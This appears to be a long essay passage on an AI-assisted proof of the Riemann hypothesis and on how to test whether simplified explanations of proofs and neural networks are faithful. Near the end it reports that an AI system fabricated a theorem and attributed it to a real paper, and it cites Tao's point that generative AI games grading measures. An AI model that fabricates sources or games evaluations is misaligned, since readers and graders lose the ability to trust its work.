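Alpöge has given one hint that might lead to an intuitive explanation. He says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary proof of a related result about the number of solutions to certain equations modulo a prime. André Weil had first proved that result around 1940.

Stepanov's idea uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, where a triple root counts as three. So if you can build a polynomial of degree 12 with a triple root at every solution you want to count, there are at most four solutions. Like the first sentence of the atlas, this gives an upper bound but no lower bound.

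The method works best when each root counts many times. If the prime is $q$ and each root counts $m$ times, the error in the ceiling is roughly $m + q/m$, ignoring constants. For a prime near 10,000, the error is about 1,000 when $m$ is 10, 200 when $m$ is 100, and 1,000 again when $m$ is 1,000. The best choice is $m = \sqrt{q}$, so the final error is about the size of $\sqrt{q}$.

Ordinary primes are harder to handle because repeated roots depend on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about $\sqrt{x}$ links for primes up to $x$, or a million links for primes up to a trillion.

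This picture makes the square root in the Riemann hypothesis seem less mysterious, but it doesn't show why a theta lift can do the job of a repeated root. Until somebody explains that, it's hard to know how much of the real proof the picture captures. Einstein's falling observer was also a good guide to only part of a theory.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have always valued proofs because people can understand them and pass them on. A proof gives you a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. You may trust a colleague's result in practice, but you could in principle go through the proof yourself. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to justify a belief.

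Nobody can go through 17 million lines alone, so by this standard anyone who accepts the theorem relies on computers and on the testimony of the people who ran them. People also accept many human proofs on testimony. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on work outside their own field.

A reader called Richard, commenting on a blog post about the proof, cited the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent. Many mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to thousands of pages, and Richard writes that nobody understands all of it. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because whoever wrote each part of the classification understood it and could be asked about a difficult step, while parts of the Riemann proof may never have had an author who could answer.

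The number theorist Brian Conrad objected to the release itself, telling The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026) takes the opposite view in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the blog post on which Richard commented. Persiflage argues that a proof once could exist only if its author understood it, but that understanding can now come after the proof, and that the alternative to publishing was to throw the proof away. Borrowing a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt, Persiflage says that Alpöge found a book in an infinite library and took it off the shelf. Everyone can now try to read it, so "the work on RH can begin". Persiflage later accepted a complaint that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

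Persiflage has the stronger argument about whether to publish. A true theorem is useful even without an explanation. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, running a simple test with each whole number up to about 106,000 is enough to settle whether a 100-digit number is prime. That guarantee now holds, and people can use it without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

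Still, De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, as a second example shows. The decimal for 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible block for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley worked out how often primes have the longest possible block, assuming a still more general form of the hypothesis. The new proof doesn't cover that form because, as Sutherland notes, it covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend further. A mathematician who understood why the ceiling holds could judge whether he is right, but someone with only the certificate would have to wait for another one.

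### Five stages and the value of friction

In August, three months before the release, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

1. Generation, which means finding a proof.
2. Verification, which means making sure it is correct.
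3. Exposition, which means writing it so that others can follow it.
4. Digestion, in which other mathematicians accept the result and absorb it into their own work.
5. Canonicalisation, in which the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

In the past, whoever completed the first stage had usually done much of the work for the next two, so mathematicians could reward the first proof and expect the rest to follow. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others. Verifying the Riemann proof took about a day. Exposition has begun but stops at the ceiling, and the last two stages can hardly start until somebody finishes the exposition.

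Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and expects it to be the hardest for AI tools to speed up. The shorter Lean proof may be a small step toward that stage, since it improves on the first proof of the same theorems. But only proof checkers have checked Sernau's version, and Tao's last two stages require mathematicians to agree.

Tao also warns against relying on a language model to write the missing exposition. When people write up a proof, the places they found difficult tend to show, for example in an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and values it because it shows readers where to slow down. A model that polishes every step equally well removes this signal, so its exposition can be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

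The unpublished write-up of the Riemann proof had an extreme form of this problem. Alpöge said that its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. Including steps this obvious makes it hard for readers to tell where the new idea is. Lean code also treats all steps alike, because every step needs a justification, even one that nobody would doubt.

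Tao's evidence is mostly personal experience. He describes fighting his way through Jean Bourgain's papers as a frustrated young man and learning Bourgain's way of thinking by doing so. Another reader might have given up, and nobody seems to have tested whether friction helps people learn proofs. Even without friction, a writer can show readers where the difficulty is. The atlas has a passage headed "Where the difficulty lives", which identifies the ceiling as the hard part. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses do the same in more detail. Both mark what remained unexplained without needing a record of the author's struggles.

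### A machine proof that experts understood

Earlier the same month, an AI system had settled another well-known problem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Like the Riemann proof, it came from an Anthropic model and has a certificate from Lean. But human experts have gone through this proof and understood it, as Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026).

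The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables each take one of two values. If such a polynomial has low degree, always stays between 0 and 1, and isn't nearly constant, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on the result.

This limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum computer looks at its data only a few times, its chance of answering yes is a low-degree polynomial in the bits of the data. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on until the unread bits hardly affect that chance. On most random inputs, it therefore needs to read somewhat more of the data than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had worked this out when they proposed the conjecture, so people already knew what it would explain.

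A machine found both proofs, and both exist in Lean, so neither fact can be the reason the Riemann proof is so hard to understand. Its length must be part of the reason, but shortening the proof by more than 99 per cent didn't produce an explanation.

A more likely reason is how much a reader has to know already. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people have mastered all of that, and Alpöge says he hasn't. In contrast, specialists in quantum computing had been working with the objects in the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for years.

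The proof's individual ingredients may be easier to understand than the way they fit together. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the argument seems so far to rely only on existing kinds of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person can. Zador isn't a mathematician and generated the atlas's maps automatically, so this is only a suggestion. But if it's right, several experts who each know part of the subject could explain the proof together, without waiting for a new theory.

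The Riemann proof was also only two weeks old in early December. Aaronson, whose reaction Torres quotes, expects distilling its ideas to take years.

### Should a paper state whether anyone can explain it?

Some institutions have begun to ask for understanding as well as correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) notes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (November 2026) describes a similar idea for hiring, in which committees would test how well candidates understand their own papers.

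Requiring a video makes sense for a conference, where people go to learn from the speakers. As a general rule for publishing mathematics, the requirement could keep out true and useful results. Alpöge could have explained his overall plan in November, but not all the arithmetic.

A milder proposal is to publish such results and have each paper state whether any person can explain them. Some people do this already. Tao mentions that several people who submitted AI-generated proofs to a database of Paul Erdős's problems said they weren't qualified to verify the proofs. A standard statement would save readers from looking for an expert who can explain a result when there isn't one, and would show other mathematicians which results are still worth explaining.

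As of early December, many people can explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has published an explanation of the ceiling that works without Lean. A claim that people understand the proof would be easy to exaggerate, since a person may feel that they understand a smooth summary until somebody asks them a question. The claim would be more reliable if it named, for each main step, a person who can explain it, so that a referee could ask them what would happen if one of the assumptions changed.

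## How to test whether a simplified explanation is faithful

A person may answer every question about a simplified explanation correctly and still be wrong about the thing it explains, because the explanation may be inaccurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that any simpler explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed perfectly with the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original.

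A short rule can give the same answers as a complicated program, so this claim isn't quite right if taken literally. For example, "add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary" predicts almost every answer of the modular addition network. But cases like this support Rudin's practical advice to use the short rule instead of the complicated program. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three short rules, based only on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate.

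COMPAS also shows what can go wrong when people explain a system by approximating it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't, because two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may use them in a way the simple model can't reproduce.

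### When a false assumption does no harm

Physicists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false. For example, under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. A standard explanation treats the molecules as points that never hit one another, although each molecule in ordinary air has several billion collisions a second. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that this kind of falsehood can improve an explanation by showing readers that the collisions make no difference to the result. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they help people understand something as long as the error is negligible for the purpose at hand.

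Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that an approximate model of a network can help people understand it, just as idealised scientific models give people real understanding even though they misrepresent the things they describe. He is responding to critics who say that an approximate model offers only a rationalisation of what the network does, because the two work in completely different ways.

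This is a good argument that an inaccurate explanation can be useful, but it doesn't show that any particular inaccuracy is harmless. Physicists know when they can treat molecules as points because they have a better theory to compare with. At about a thousand times atmospheric pressure, nitrogen molecules take up so much of the space that the pressure is roughly twice what Boyle's law predicts. Einstein's lift thought experiment gave only half the actual bending of starlight passing the Sun, and he needed the full theory of general relativity to find the error. For most large networks, nobody has a better theory that would show where a simple explanation stops working.

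It therefore makes little sense to call an explanation faithful without saying for what purpose and over what range of cases. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the purpose can vary. Suppose a program decides whether a scan shows cancer. A doctor wants to know whether the patient has cancer, an auditor wants to know what the program will decide, and a developer wants to know where the program goes wrong. An explanation that helps the auditor a great deal may not help the doctor at all.

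### Counting agreements

The simplest measure of fidelity to a system is agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the system give the same output:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{inputs on which the outputs match}}{\text{all inputs tested}}.$$

Suppose a bank has a network that flags suspicious card payments, and an investigator explains it with the rule that it flags anything over £1,000. That is true for domestic payments, but the network flags any foreign payment over £100. The investigator tests the rule on 1,000 payments. The rule matches the network on all 940 domestic payments. Of the 60 foreign payments, ten are for less than £100, so neither the rule nor the network flags them. The other 50 are for between £100 and £1,000, so the network flags them and the rule doesn't. The rule therefore matches the network on 950 of the 1,000 payments, or 95 per cent.

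For payments abroad, however, the rule matches the network on only 10 of 60, or 17 per cent. A customer who relied on the rule would wrongly expect to pay a £300 hotel bill abroad without trouble. If payments abroad grew to a third of the bank's total, with the same mix of amounts, agreement would drop to 72 per cent, even though neither the network nor the rule had changed.

Even the 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If 20 of the payments at home were for more than £1,000, the network flagged 70 payments in total. Someone who thought it never flagged anything would be right about the other 930, or 93 per cent. When a system gives the same answer most of the time, an uninformative explanation can score almost as well as a good one.

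The investigator could avoid both problems by reporting agreement separately for each kind of payment and testing many payments of the rare kinds. But that works only for kinds somebody has thought of.

### Simple models that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found hidden failures like this when they simplified networks with standard research tools. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as ( [ ] { } ), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers tested whether the networks could choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten places back.

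The networks seem to solve this in two steps. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses the depth to find the unmatched bracket. To get a simpler picture of the second step, Friedman and colleagues took the lists of numbers that this layer uses to compare positions, kept the few directions that varied most across 1,000 training strings, and discarded the rest.

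With only four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on strings with a familiar pattern of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Anyone who had studied only the simplified network would have thought the original was much worse at handling unfamiliar patterns than it was.

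A different simplification made the network seem more accurate than it was. Earlier research had found that the final layer of such networks puts almost all its attention on the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75 per cent of the brackets right and the simplified version did slightly better.

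One likely reason for the first failure is that the researchers used training data to decide what to keep. A direction that hardly varies in a thousand ordinary strings looks unimportant, even if the network needs it for unusual ones. But forcing the attention onto one position requires no data, and that simplification failed too, so the reliance on training data can't explain both failures.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the networks on Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested functions and on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be wider when a network had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than when several clues in the nearby text could help. This is a problem for explaining exact reasoning, because a simplified model may look most convincing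 on familiar examples of the same tasks where it is least reliable on new ones.

### Shorter explanations and larger errors

Making an explanation more accurate usually makes it longer. The cup of coffee from the start of the report is a simple example. It begins at 90 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, and the table compares several rules for its temperature with Newton's law of cooling.

| Rule | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes |
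|---|---|---|
| It loses 3.5 degrees every minute | 55.0 | −15.0 |
| It loses 3.5 degrees a minute at first, and this rate falls by 0.175 every minute | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| The same, with a further correction to the rate | 62.3 | 24.4 |
| Every minute it loses 5 per cent of what remains above room temperature | 61.9 | 35.0 |
| Newton's law | 62.5 | 35.6 |

The first three rules get progressively longer and, over ten minutes, more accurate. Over half an hour, all three are poor. The second predicts that the coffee starts warming up again after 20 minutes, because its rate of loss has fallen below zero by then.

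The fourth rule is almost as short as the first, but it never differs from Newton's law by as much as a degree. It does better because it uses a percentage of what remains, which is a more suitable idea than the fixed number of degrees that the other rules use and then correct. How much accuracy you have to give up for brevity therefore depends on the concepts you have. For the Jacobian counterexample, the idea of multiplying two polynomials made the explanation shorter without making it less accurate. Perhaps nobody will find such an idea for Schwartz's top quarks, in which case a short explanation will always lose some accuracy.

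### Why a reader's impression isn't enough

*The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, gives a reason to doubt that people can tell a good explanation by reading it. In the first experiment, 16 graduate students rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things. Each student then wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how four of these things worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, and rated their understanding again. Next, the students were asked a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had known at the beginning.

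The students' ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. After reading the expert's account, they still rated their original knowledge lower than they had at first. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Across 12 studies, they found that it was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or the plots of stories. People know whether they can name a capital city or bake a cake, but they can think they understand a zip until they have to explain what the teeth do.

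These experiments measured what people thought they already knew, not how they judged an explanation someone had just given them. We can reasonably expect a similar problem, though, because a summary can leave a reader with the same vague sense of how the parts fit together. Asking readers to write out the missing steps is an easy way to check for this.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from law-school admission tests, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations gave no further improvement over showing only its answer and how confident it was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

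*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that a faithful explanation can fail to improve people's decisions. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, which was a completely faithful explanation because it was the model itself, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with just two variables were better at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely when that would have helped them, and showing people the formula made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people.

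Chen, Feng and colleagues offer a more general reason for mixed results like these. Most explanations come only from the system being explained, so they contain no independent information about whether it is right. People have to supply that from their own knowledge. Suppose a program rates a film review as positive and highlights the word "excellent" in the phrase "anything but excellent". Readers can spot the mistake only if they know English.

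That knowledge can also mislead people. In experiments by Chen, Feng and colleagues, people were more likely to agree with a prediction if its explanation fitted their intuitions. They were also more likely to agree when the researchers had removed the chance to use intuition, which left them nothing to judge the explanation by. The researchers note that the experiments support their theory but don't directly test its main theorems.

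### How experts grade AI-written proofs

In research mathematics, few people have the knowledge to notice that an explanation is wrong. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, recruits such people to judge proofs written by AI. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten of these problems. At least two of the project's 30 expert referees graded each proof, without knowing which system had written it.

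The editors used the referees' reports to give each proof one of four grades. Of the 39 proofs, they judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Referees commented on the exposition and whether the proof credited earlier work, but correctness counted most. The editors told them that a correct and comprehensible proof should never get a grade below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

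This rule makes sense for finding out which problems a system can solve, but it means the grades show little about how well the proofs explain anything. One topology proof received minor revisions even though its referees agreed that the writing wasn't fit to publish. It used "admissible" throughout without defining it. A proof about lattices was graded essentially flawless, though a referee described it as the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In contrast, a clearly written proof about matroids was rejected because it replaced the most important step with a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations.

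A proof in computability theory is the clearest example of a correct result with a bad simplified explanation. Halfway through, the proof summarizes the strategy for the rest. One referee called this summary "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description", but still rated the whole proof essentially flawless because none of the technical steps relied on it. That rating is fair to the theorem, but a busy reader would probably read only the summary and miss that it was wrong.

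Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hardest ones. One proof spelled out that $(d-1)-b$ equals $d-b-1$. Tao has the same complaint about AI-written mathematics in general. Fluent use of technical terms can also mislead readers. After the first batch, Abouzaid said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the answers were hard to check because they contained mistakes that no person who knew the vocabulary would make.

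Some errors would get past most readers. In a proof about a random process, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting point, when it applies only to almost every one. ChatGPT had called this the key point in its submission. According to the report on that proof, a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. On another problem, the system invented a theorem essentially the same as the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the person who had set the problem.

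Experts don't always agree with each other, either. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with the second-batch proofs, excluded one system's because they had so many errors, and kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 proofs.

First Proof changed its grading for its third batch, in October 2026, so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but about a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition (First Proof, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on only four problems. It also warns against combining the results with those of an earlier batch into one success rate, because both the problems and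 the scoring had changed.

Separate scores are a clear improvement, but a high score for exposition means only that experts found a proof well written. Training systems on such scores could be risky. Tao argues that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what people want to measure, because it aims for output that looks satisfactory.

A more direct test would be to give some experts only the summary of a proof and ask them where the argument uses each assumption and what would go wrong without it. Other experts could then mark their answers against the full proof. This would measure how well the summary represents the argument, and a misleading summary would do badly even if it was a pleasure to read.

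### What each test can miss

Interventions can mislead, even though they seem like the best protection against a convincing but false explanation of a system. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions" in experiments that change a network's activity along a chosen direction. Such a direction can combine two components. One carries the information the researchers are looking for but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but normally stays the same. Changing both together alters the output as the researchers predicted, but through a route the network doesn't ordinarily use.

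In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the examples are useful but argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, so that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Whoever is right, a successful intervention is stronger evidence if the altered activity resembles the network's normal activity.

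A proof establishes only the statement it proves, so a summary of it can be false even if every line of the proof is correct. You can also prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input, without explaining how the network works.

| Test | What it measures | What can pass without being faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the explanation and the system give the same output on the inputs tested | A rule that works only on ordinary inputs, or that gives the same answers for different reasons |
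| Prediction of behaviour | How well someone who has read the explanation can predict the system's answers to new questions | A false account of the method that implies the same answers, such as Haiku's story about carrying the 1 |
| Intervention | Whether changing part of the system changes its output as the explanation predicts | An explanation whose rival makes the same prediction, as the clock and the pizza often do, or one that depends on an artificial change |
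| Proof | Whether a precise statement holds in every case it covers | A misleading summary of a correct proof, or an explanation that the proof of accuracy never uses |
| Human performance on new problems | Whether people do better after a lesson than without it | A useful method that the machine never used, or a general habit such as the grandmasters may have picked up |
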